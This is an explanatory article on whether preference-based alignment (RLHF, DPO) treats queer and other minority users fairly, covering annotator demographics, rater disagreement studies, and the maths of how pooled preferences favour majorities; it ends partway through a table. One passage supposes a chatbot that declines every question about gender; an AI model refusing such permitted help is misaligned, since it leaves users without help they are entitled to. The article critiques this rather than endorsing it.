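# Fairness of preference-based alignment for queer and other minority users

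## How models are tuned on human preferences, and what unfairness to a minority means

Preference-based alignment, or preference tuning, is the part of a chatbot's training that uses judgments about which of two or more answers is better. Developers use it to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that people find helpful and inoffensive. The judgments come from particular people, or from AI models following instructions that particular people wrote, and social groups differ in what they find helpful or offensive. A model can therefore learn the norms of its judges, or of the majority of them, and serve other people less well.

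LGBTQIA+ people are lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender, queer, intersex or asexual, or have another minority sexuality or gender. "Queer" is a shorter umbrella term for the same people. They are a minority in almost any group of annotators, and many societies still disagree about how to discuss their lives. Some of the research covers only transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse (TGNB) people. Research on race, dialect or religion is often relevant to the same questions, but a result for one minority may not hold for another.

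### One question, from raw text to ranked answers

Suppose a sixteen-year-old types, "I think I'm nonbinary. How do I come out to my parents?" The model's reply depends on several rounds of training.

The first round is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a base model that follows a question about the capital of France with questions about other capitals. A base model might continue the teenager's line as a forum post, then add replies as kind or as cruel as those in its training text.

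The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic recipe, used for OpenAI's InstructGPT. Hired labelers wrote good answers, and this stage used about 13,000 prompts. After SFT, the model replies in the voice of an assistant. If a user asks about coming out, the model will tend to sound like whoever wrote the examples on that subject, or on the nearest subject the examples cover.

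Preferences enter only after SFT. The SFT model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and an annotator marks the better one. Answer A might suggest a calm moment, offer some opening words and ask whether the teenager would be safe if the parents reacted badly. Answer B might advise waiting until adulthood and seeing a therapist first. In the standard setup, the training record includes the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, but not the annotator's reasons or whether the annotator has ever come out to anyone.

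### From choices to scores

To learn from such records, developers need an assumption about how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer has a score and the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(\text{annotator prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \sigma(d), \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the score, $d$ is the gap between the two scores, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. The formula has no term for who is choosing, so each answer gets a single score even when annotators disagree.

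A reward model estimates these scores. It is a language model, usually a copy of the SFT model, with an added layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ as small as possible on average, where $y_w$ is the answer that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the chat model to earn high scores, by maximising

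$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

In the first term, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts $x$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and over answers $y$ that the model in training generates, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that model gives to an answer, and $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model from which tuning started. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty exists because the reward model is accurate only for text resembling its training data, and a chat model that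 moves too far from the reference model can produce nonsense that scores highly.

The value of $\beta$ determines how strongly the tuned model favours higher-scoring answers. The model that maximises this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is 1. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equal chances, and B's score is higher by 1, which corresponds to annotators choosing B 73 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal tuned model also gives B 73 per cent of the time, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it gives B more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Users then almost never see A, although 27 per cent of judgments favoured it. Real training stops short of this optimum but pushes the model towards it.

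Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the relation around: if the ideal model follows from the scores, the scores also follow from the ideal model. Up to a quantity that depends only on the prompt, and so cancels when two answers to that prompt are compared, an answer's score is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. This is the implicit reward, the amount by which tuning has raised or lowered the answer's probability. Putting it into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that works on the preference pairs directly:

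$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $s(y)$ is the implicit reward of an answer, and $\mathcal{D}$ now contains the judged pairs; the other symbols are the same as before. Each training step raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks in the wrong order. With $\beta = 0.1$, an implicit preference of 73 per cent requires the ratio between the two answers' probabilities to shift by a factor of about 22,000. Because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, a rise of about 5 per cent per token is enough to produce this shift in an answer of 200 tokens.

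The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, and Lambert notes that in practice the probabilities of both often fall, with the rejected answer's falling further. Training on a pair in which annotators preferred the supportive answer on a minority topic therefore does not guarantee that the model will give more answers like it. Some third kind of answer, which no annotator saw, may become more likely instead.

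### What developers do now

Few leading developers rely on human preference judgments alone. Lambert estimates that a human judgment costs a dollar or more, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. Many pipelines therefore use AI feedback for most comparisons, and some send the difficult ones to people. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced for its Claude models, a language model revises answers to follow written principles, then uses the same principles to choose between pairs of answers. Anthropic has since moved to a longer constitution that explains its reasoning. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how it intends its models to behave, and has trained reasoning models to consult its written policies. In a newer technique, an AI judge checks each answer against a rubric, a checklist specific to that prompt.

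Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is high in noise and low in bias, while AI preference data is low in noise and high in bias. Fifty annotators would probably split over answers A and B. One AI judge applying one principle may give the same verdict fifty times, and if that verdict is wrong for the teenager, the data will contain no dissenting votes to reveal the error. The written documents at least let outsiders compare how a model behaves with what its company intended, though outsiders largely don't know how hard each company works to make its models follow them.

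### Four ways to treat a minority worse

"Unfair" can mean several things. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby et al., 2022) sorts harms into five types. Two closely fit chatbots: representational harm, which means portraying a group worse, and quality-of-service harm, which means serving its members worse. Suppression of a group's speech and its lack of influence over the training target also deserve separate attention in preference tuning.

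Worse portrayal includes stereotypes and demeaning depictions. It also includes leaving a group out altogether, as described in *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of image generators. A portrayal can be worse without being insulting. *Unequal Voices* (2025) examines how models simulate queer people and converse with them, and whether everyone gets "the fullness of human experience". A chatbot that makes every story about a nonbinary teenager a story of rejection fails that standard, even if the stories are sympathetic.

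*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) divides worse service into alienation, extra labour and loss of benefit. The teenager might experience all three in one conversation if the chatbot calls them a daughter, makes them explain what nonbinary means, and then still gives advice about something else. In *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied answers about mental health and concluded that unfairness may lie in subtle differences of interpretation and explanation, which a check for abusive wording would miss.

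Suppression of speech affects queer people as writers. In *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics*, Tomasev and colleagues (2021) cite language systems that rated drag queens' language as toxic. Drag performers may use reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves without contempt. A chatbot can make the same mistake by refusing to edit a poem that contains such words, and a reward model can make it by giving an answer a lower score for its slang.

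The last kind, lack of influence, concerns who decides what a good answer is. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method aligned the model to "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, ask more generally whose values a model encodes, and which come first, when training pools the preferences of many crowdworkers. Influence also has practical value; Tomasev and colleagues argue that queer perspectives during development might have prevented the toxicity errors. Finding out whether queer people had a say requires records of who wrote the rules and who judged the pairs, because a chatbot's answers can't show this.

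A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. A chatbot that declines every question about gender never produces a stereotype, but it doesn't help the teenager. Another might give excellent advice while its filter blocks the poem. A team with no queer members might write considerate rules and score well on every visible measure, yet the people affected would still have no say when the rules change. Test results for InstructGPT show a similar split. It produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than its predecessor when the prompt asked for respect, but Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on two tests of stereotyping. They also warn, citing earlier work, that reducing toxicity can make a model worse at handling text from under-represented groups.

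### Which stage caused the harm?

Suppose the finished chatbot tells the teenager that being nonbinary is probably a phase. The model may have picked this up from its pretraining text and kept it through later training. It may have learned it from a demonstrator's example answer in SFT. Or earlier versions of the model may rarely have said it, until training on annotators' preferences made such answers more common. The chatbot's output looks the same in each case, but the first calls for different pretraining text, the second for different demonstrations, and the third for different annotators.

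To tell these apart, researchers have to run the same test on the model after each stage. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) did this for TGNB people, testing four base models in four versions each: untouched, after SFT, after DPO applied directly to the base model, and after SFT followed by DPO. The last two versions matter because the effect of DPO may depend on the model it starts from.

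The test must also work on a model that cannot yet hold a conversation, so Ovalle and colleagues gave every version the beginning of a sentence, such as "Alex came out as genderfluid and", and examined the continuation. This makes the comparison fair, but it differs somewhat from how people use a chatbot.

The effect of a training stage depends on its data, so a sudden change at one stage should be interpreted with care. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) gives an example from outside fairness research. In the prompt, a user says that a coin flip will decide whether they request a harmless task or a harmful one, and the text stops just before the result. A neutral predictor should give heads and tails equal chances. In one version of OLMo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, a bias towards the harmless task was absent after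 SFT and appeared at DPO. In a sister version that went through the same stages, it never appeared. The first version's preference pairs ranked chat answers and the second's ranked the quality of reasoning, so the likely cause is the content of the pairs rather than DPO itself.

Biases from pretraining can also carry over into the later stages. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports on two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest. A bias that first appears during preference tuning may therefore come from the reward model's base model.

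Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a stronger design, tuning each of two base models on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds per combination. If a bias follows the base model across datasets, pretraining is the more likely source; if it follows the dataset, tuning is. They found that pretraining mattered more, but they studied SFT and cognitive biases such as the framing effect, so the same balance may not hold for preference tuning and queer users.

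The repeated seeds are necessary. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten copies of a small model that differed only in their random seed. Overall scores on one stereotype test varied by about 4 percentage points between copies, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by more than 19 points. A difference of that size between two training stages for one small group could therefore be due to chance.

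A "base" model can carry preferences from an earlier generation of models before anyone tunes it. According to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), the developers of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 used earlier, already tuned Qwen models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. Current training recipes also make the stages harder to separate, because developers repeat rounds of tuning or merge several specialist models into one. The makers of the most widely used chatbots do not release their intermediate versions, so outsiders can measure a harm in those systems but cannot trace it to a particular training stage.

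## Who supplies the preferences

A standard preference record leaves out who made the choice, but for a handful of systems, developers surveyed their annotators and published the answers. Those surveys show that some annotators were queer, in some pools at a higher rate than in the general population.

### What developers have disclosed

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) gives one of the fullest accounts of who the raters were, in this case for Sparrow, a research chatbot from DeepMind. The raters came from a crowdsourcing platform and had to be UK residents who spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. They picked the best of several replies at each turn of a conversation, and they also tried to make Sparrow break its rules, one of which banned stereotypes. Of the raters, 84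 per cent were heterosexual, 9 per cent bisexual, 5 per cent homosexual and 2 per cent of another orientation. Fifty-four per cent were female, 45 per cent male and 1 per cent genderqueer or gender non-conforming.

Anthropic published a similar table in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). It had hired 324 US crowdworkers to try to provoke a model into harmful answers, a practice called red teaming. The workers also compared pairs of replies for harmfulness, using their own definitions of "harmful", and Anthropic trained a preference model on those comparisons. Of the 115 workers who answered a survey, 81.7 per cent were heterosexual, 12.2 per cent bisexual and 4.3 per cent gay or lesbian. One person was non-binary.

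Nineteen InstructGPT labelers answered OpenAI's voluntary survey, giving their gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but the results that Ouyang and colleagues published include nothing on sexual orientation. The 5.6 per cent listed as "nonbinary / other" amounts to one person. Filipino and Bangladeshi labelers, at 22 per cent each, outnumbered Americans, at 17 per cent. OpenAI's previous survey, of 21 labelers, had found a group that leaned White and American. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by the same researchers, says that labelers should include members of the groups a model will affect.

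For *LaMDA* (2022), a paper on an earlier dialogue model, Google surveyed the people who had labelled its conversations for safety. Just over 70 per cent of the US pool were heterosexual, about 9 per cent gay or lesbian and 8 per cent bisexual. The latest of these disclosures, Google DeepMind's *STAR* (2024), reports the ethnicity, gender, disability status, age and religion of its US red teamers and annotators, but not their sexual orientation.

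None of these tables describes the annotators of a chatbot in use in late 2026. Many comparisons now come from AI judges, which have no demographics to report. The nearest equivalent is the text of the judge's instructions and a description of its training data.

Population surveys put the older figures in context. Gallup's *LGBTQ+ Identification Holds at 9% in U.S.* (2026), based on interviews from 2025, reports that 9 per cent of US adults identify as LGBTQ+. Of these, 58.6 per cent are bisexual and about a third are gay or lesbian, according to Gay City News' *LGBTQ people make up 9% of US population, latest Gallup poll shows*. Nitzberg (2026) reported for Fox News, in *New poll finds 9% of US adults identify as LGBTQ+*, that 86 per cent of adults say they are heterosexual and 5 per cent give no answer. The UK figures below come from the 2024 edition of *Sexual orientation, UK*, a bulletin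 of the Office for National Statistics (ONS).

| Group (per cent) | Heterosexual | Gay or lesbian | Bisexual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparrow raters, UK | 84 | 5 | 9 |
| Anthropic red team, US | 81.7 | 4.3 | 12.2 |
| LaMDA safety annotators, US | just over 70 | 9 | 8 |
| US adults, 2025 | 86 | 3 | 5 |
| UK adults, 2024 | 93.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

All three annotator pools contain a larger share of gay, lesbian and bisexual people than the country they came from. Crowdworkers tend to be young, which accounts for some of this. The Advocate reports that 23 per cent of Americans under 30 identify as LGBTQ+ in the Gallup data. Age can't account for all of the difference in Sparrow's pool, because ONS estimates that even among people aged 16 to 24, only 8.0 per cent are lesbian, gay or bisexual, and most of Sparrow's raters were older. The numbers are uncertain, however. Only 19 of Anthropic's respondents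 were gay, lesbian or bisexual, and 209 of its crowdworkers didn't answer the survey.

The gender tables for Sparrow, InstructGPT and Anthropic's red team have no separate row for transgender annotators, so a transgender woman who answered "female" is counted with all other women. One of the surveys for LaMDA, given to 20 crowdworkers, did not offer a nonbinary option.

A group's share of the worker pool does not reveal its share of the judgments. About 50 of Anthropic's roughly 300 workers produced some 80 per cent of the red-team conversations. Because Anthropic collected the data anonymously, it could not connect workers' demographics to their contributions, so those 50 might have included many queer people or none.

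Hiring can also narrow the range of opinion. OpenAI could not legally choose contractors by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging for sensitive speech. It also favoured candidates who agreed with its researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75 per cent agreement on flagging sensitive text and ranking answers. An applicant who disagreed with the researchers about what was insulting was therefore less likely to be hired.

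Queer annotators are outnumbered even when a pool includes a generous share of them. Sparrow's pool had about five heterosexual raters for every rater of another orientation, and about 1% of its raters were genderqueer. If the groups disagree about an answer, a single pooled score will usually be closer to the larger group's view. Whether this harms queer users depends on how often the groups disagree and whether the data contain prompts about queer lives.

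### The same comments, three groups of raters

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) measured that disagreement directly. They had three pools of US raters aged 18 to 35 rate the same 25,500 comments from a defunct news-commenting platform. One pool was LGBTQ, one was African American, and the control pool had members of neither group. A third of the comments mentioned LGBTQ people, a third mentioned African Americans, and a third mentioned neither. Five people from each pool rated each comment, producing 382,500 annotations.

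Goyal and colleagues required annotators to score 75 per cent on a screening test, as such studies often do. They left ambiguous questions about the two groups out of the test because including them might have screened out the disagreements they wanted to study.

Raters scored comments for toxicity on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", where "toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. They used three-point scales for identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats. The table gives the odds that a control rater would choose a more severe label, divided by the same odds for a rater from the other pool. A value below 1 means the control raters were more lenient.

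| Label | Control against LGBTQ | Control against African American |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | 0.957 | 0.986 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 0.905 | 0.942 |
| Insult | 0.930 | 1.066 |
| Profanity | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Threat | 0.820 | 0.714 |

LGBTQ raters were slightly more severe on every label. An odds ratio of 0.957 means that if they called 20 per cent of comments toxic, the control raters would call 19.3 per cent toxic. With so many ratings, even a gap this small is statistically significant.

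A small average difference between two pools of raters can hide large disagreements that cancel out. The mean toxicity scores of the LGBTQ and control pools differed by at least one point on 12.5 per cent of comments, and each pool gave the higher score on some of them. The overall pattern reversed among these comments, with the control pool rating 6.6 per cent of them toxic on average and the LGBTQ pool 5.3 per cent. Goyal and colleagues caution against reading that gap as statistically significant.

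In one of their examples, four of five control raters but no LGBTQ raters marked the comment "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" as toxic. Another comment called homosexuality and "transgender sex" deviations from normal human behaviour, and all five LGBTQ raters but no control raters found it toxic. A filter trained only on the control ratings would tend to make both kinds of error, blocking the first comment and allowing the second.

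These extreme cases come from the 100 comments with the widest gaps. With five raters per pool, two control pools would also differ by a full point on some comments, so part of the 12.5 per cent is due to chance. Goyal and colleagues also report that 71 per cent of the comments with strong disagreement mentioned an identity, compared with 49 per cent of those with none. The sample was designed so that two thirds of its comments mentioned one of the two groups, which makes this contrast less striking.

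The disagreements carried over into trained models. Goyal and colleagues trained one toxicity classifier on each pool's ratings and tested all three on HateCheck, a public test set for hate-speech detection. They measured the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one. The classifier trained on LGBTQ raters' ratings scored 0.792, the control classifier 0.746 and the African American one 0.709. The LGBTQ classifier came last on a test set from the same news comments, but ordinary crowdworkers had labelled that set, so a model that had learned a different standard would lose points.

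A separate test measured whether the classifiers mistook harmless sentences containing identity words for toxic ones. Training on LGBTQ ratings improved the results for "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim", and slightly for "gay". Training on African American ratings improved the result for "muslim" but worsened those for "gay" and "queer". Recruiting raters from one minority does not necessarily protect another. The same problem may arise within an LGBTQ pool, since gay men's ratings might not represent those of transgender women.

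### Training chat models on one group's ratings

Goyal and colleagues studied classifiers of online comments rather than chatbot answers. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, studied chatbots more directly by using different groups' ratings in preference tuning. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant read five answers to prompts about gender and rated each one for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, on scales from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt-answer pairs. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, which was sometimes given instructions such as to answer as a believer in patriarchy, so they contained much that participants could disagree about. People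 who rated the same answer gave it different marks in about 85 per cent of cases.

Some of the disagreement was between social groups. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18 per cent lower than women's. Conservatives had 27 per cent higher odds than liberals of rating an answer as more emotionally aware, and Black participants had 44 per cent higher odds than White participants. Ali and colleagues describe these figures as if they were differences in the ratings themselves, but a percentage change in odds is larger than the corresponding percentage change in probability. For example, if a White participant had a 40 per cent chance of giving a favourable rating, a Black participant with 44 per cent higher odds would have a 49 per cent chance.

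The survey did not record sexual orientation. It asked for pronouns, and 18 people (1.6 per cent) chose "they/them". None of this group's ratings differed significantly from women's, but 18 people are too few for that to mean much. The study therefore offers evidence about queer users only by analogy with gender, race and politics.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to tune seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from one group at a time. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those tuned on men's. Emotional awareness was 4.9 points higher in models tuned on liberals' ratings than in those tuned on conservatives', and 4.6 points higher in models tuned on White participants' ratings than in those tuned on Black participants'.

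Black participants had found the same answers more emotionally aware than White participants did, and a different judge might have scored the resulting models differently. The scores therefore do not show that Black participants gave worse feedback. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85 per cent of the time on 50 answers, which supports its use as a judge in general but does not show whose idea of emotional awareness it applied.

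How disagreement between raters was handled mattered more than which group was chosen. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untuned model, averaging the ratings of each answer lowered it by 0.229, taking a majority vote lowered it by 0.158, and using one rater's mark lowered it by 0.146. Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed lowered it by 0.039, but that rule also threw away most of the data. The result for averaging is more informative because averaging leaves one rating per answer, as a majority vote does, and still came close to keeping every rating. This is probably because an average reflects how strongly the dissenters objected, while a majority vote discards their ratings. A finer scale also helped, since reducing the five-point ratings to agree or disagree cut the improvement from 0.242 to 0.198.

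This result is good news for a minority that notices harms the majority overlooks, but the experiment measured only average toxicity, as scored by one AI judge. It did not test whether people in any group preferred the models trained on their ratings.

### Whether the answers are preferences at all

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that ratings often don't report what people prefer, although these studies treat them as if they do. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion (non-attitudes) or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind (constructed preferences). Other ratings come from misreading the task. A genuine preference should stay roughly the same when someone is asked the same question again or in different words.

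Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for pairs of ratings that one person gave to near-identical items. PRISM, published by Kirk and colleagues in 2024, contains people's numerical scores for chatbot answers, and some participants happened to score the same exchange more than once. PluriHarms, from 2026, contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart, which was true of 20 per cent of the pairs in PRISM and 36 per cent in PluriHarms.

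In 44 of the PRISM cases the exchange was identical word for word. The researchers classified 25 of those as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, and only one looked like a genuine but unsettled view. One participant gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

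Annotators' inconsistency also affected the overall judgements of harm. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

That figure measures how much the verdicts depend on who remains in the pool, not whether the filtered verdicts are better. People who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select for severity. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also accept that many ordinary comparisons, in which one answer is clearly better, probably capture stable preferences.

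Their argument weakens some claims about group preferences more than others. Random inconsistency tends to blur differences between groups rather than create them, so it doesn't explain well the small average gaps in Goyal and colleagues' data, where each pool of raters gave 127,500 toxicity ratings. It explains much better some of the large splits on individual comments, each of which is based on ten people who each rated the comment once.

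A harder problem is that groups may understand the question differently. When asked whether a comment would make people leave a discussion, an LGBTQ rater may picture LGBTQ readers, while a control rater may picture readers in general. Each could answer consistently and the two could still disagree, even if they share the same values. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the question would not reveal this difference. Researchers would have to ask raters how they understood the question.

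This argument is not a reason to discount minority annotators. In PluriHarms, demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer cannot identify unreliable raters from these traits. Filtering out raters who contradict themselves is also different from discarding answers on which raters disagree. The consensus rule in Ali and colleagues' experiment discarded all ratings of such answers, both the majority's and the minority's, and gave the weakest results of all.

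On questions about queer life, queer annotators' preferences might even be more stable than other annotators'. An annotator who has never thought about coming out to a parent must invent a view of the sixteen-year-old's two answers on the spot, while one who has come out to a parent may already hold a view and give the same judgment if asked again. The usual pipeline gives both judgments the same weight. This difference in stability is a conjecture, and testing it would mean asking queer and other annotators the same questions about queer life at least twice.

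## How pooling preferences favours the majority

A reward model gives each answer to a prompt one score, regardless of who judged it. When two groups of annotators disagree, the score is a compromise in which the larger group has more weight. Tuning the chatbot on these scores then exaggerates the larger group's advantage, so the chatbot gives that group's answer almost every time.

### Two groups, one score

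Take two new answers to the sixteen-year-old who wants to come out to their parents. Answer A encourages an honest talk soon. Answer B suggests first finding somewhere to stay in case the talk goes badly. Suppose that 95 per cent of raters choose A with probability 0.8, while the other 5 per cent, who have had such talks themselves, choose A with probability 0.1. The numbers are hypothetical. If everyone judges equally often, A's share of wins is

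$$0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.765$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 76.5 per cent win rate corresponds to a score gap of $\ln(0.765/0.235)$, or about 1.18. A reward model trained only on the majority would have scored A higher by 1.39, and one trained only on the minority would have scored B higher by 2.20. The pooled gap is close to the majority's and has the wrong sign for the minority.

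The minority's votes are also hard to spot in the data. B wins 23.5 per cent of comparisons, but 19 of those percentage points come from the majority, whose members choose B a fifth of the time, and only 4.5 come from the minority. Because the data don't show who voted, a minority rater's choice based on experience looks the same as a majority rater's occasional change of mind.

With this score gap, the ideal tuned model multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by $e^{1.18/\beta}$. If the reference model gives the two answers equal chances, $\beta = 1$ produces odds of 3.3 to 1, the same as the raters' split. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, or about 134,000 to 1. The same calculation applies to DPO.

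| Minority's share of judgments | A's win rate | Odds for A, β = 1 | Odds for A, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 80% | 4 to 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 |
| 5% | 76.5% | 3.3 to 1 | 134,000 to 1 |
| 10% | 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 21,000 to 1 |
| 20% | 66% | 1.9 to 1 | 760 to 1 |
| 35% | 55.5% | 1.2 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the minority's share from 5 to 10 per cent would cut the odds against B by a factor of six, but no user would notice. The minority would have to supply about 35 per cent of the judgments for B to appear one time in ten, and 43 per cent for the two answers to be equally likely. Recruiting more queer annotators therefore does little for queer users on a question like this one if the annotators' share stays near their share of the population and the chat model receives only a single pooled score.

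Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this effect preference collapse. In their simplest example, 51 per cent of labelers prefer one answer, and a model that maximises reward with no penalty for departing from the reference model gives that answer every time. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the model gives it about 60 per cent of the time. Near-ties therefore stay fairly open, but modest, clear majorities still become near-certainties.

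The reference model's initial bias also affects the result. If it gives A nine times as often as B, the tuned model favours A by 29 to 1 even with $\beta = 1$. If it favours B by the same amount, the tuned model still favours B by nearly 3 to 1, although most raters prefer A. Xiao and colleagues note that this bias remains even when the reward model is perfect. In their tests with two small open models, the reference model usually gave one of two sampled answers nearly all the probability, perhaps because the answers differed in length. The strength of a chatbot's preference therefore may not match that of its raters.

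Giving the same answer almost every time is not in itself a mistake. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified setting in which one model serves everyone and each person's benefit is a linear function of an answer's features. In that setting, the model with the highest average benefit always picks the same answer, and mixing in the other answer lowers the average. Matching the raters' shares would also do little for the teenager, who would get the housing advice in a random 23.5 per cent of conversations. The more serious questions are whether pooling picks the right answer and whether everyone has to get the same one.

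### What the impossibility result proves

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a general version of the pooling step. With unlimited data, the reward model that best fits the pooled comparisons predicts the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by how much data each group supplied. A weighted average lies furthest from whatever has the least weight in it. For a group $u$ that supplies a share $\eta(u)$ of the data,

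$$\text{distance}(p_u, p_{\text{pooled}}) \ \ge\ \epsilon\,\big(1-\eta(u)\big)$$

where $p_u$ is the group's own pattern of choices and $\epsilon$ measures how far that group stands apart from the others. With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is simply the distance between them. In the example it is $0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$, so the bound is 0.665 for the minority and 0.035 for the majority. Those are exactly the distances from 0.765 to 0.1 and to 0.8.

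The impossibility theorem carries this distance through to the chat model. It concerns the alignment gap, meaning how much worse the pooled model does for a group, by that group's own reward and after the usual penalty, than a model tuned for the group alone:

$$\text{gap}(u) \ \ge\ \frac{c}{\beta^2}\,\epsilon\,\big(1-\eta(u)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the same for every group. It depends on the reward's features and on the smallest probability the model gives to any answer, and it is positive when those features are not redundant. The gap is larger for groups with more distinctive preferences or a smaller share of the data. The proof squares the distance between two sets of reward parameters, so $\epsilon$ and $1-\eta(u)$ should strictly be squared. Squaring them lowers the bound but doesn't change its direction.

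The theorem assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that rewards are linear in bounded features, that data are unlimited, and that one group differs more from the rest than any other group does. Chakraborty and colleagues call that group the minority, though it need not be the smallest. "Impossibility" is also a strong word for the finding, which is that one reward function cannot equal two different ones and that the resulting loss has a lower bound. The theorem doesn't establish that the loss is large enough to matter, or that any group ends up worse off than before tuning.

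The experiments provide more evidence about the effect of group size. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators. One group preferred answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other preferred answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. They then trained a single reward model on both groups' preferences and tested how well it predicted each group's choices.

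| Majority to minority in the data | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
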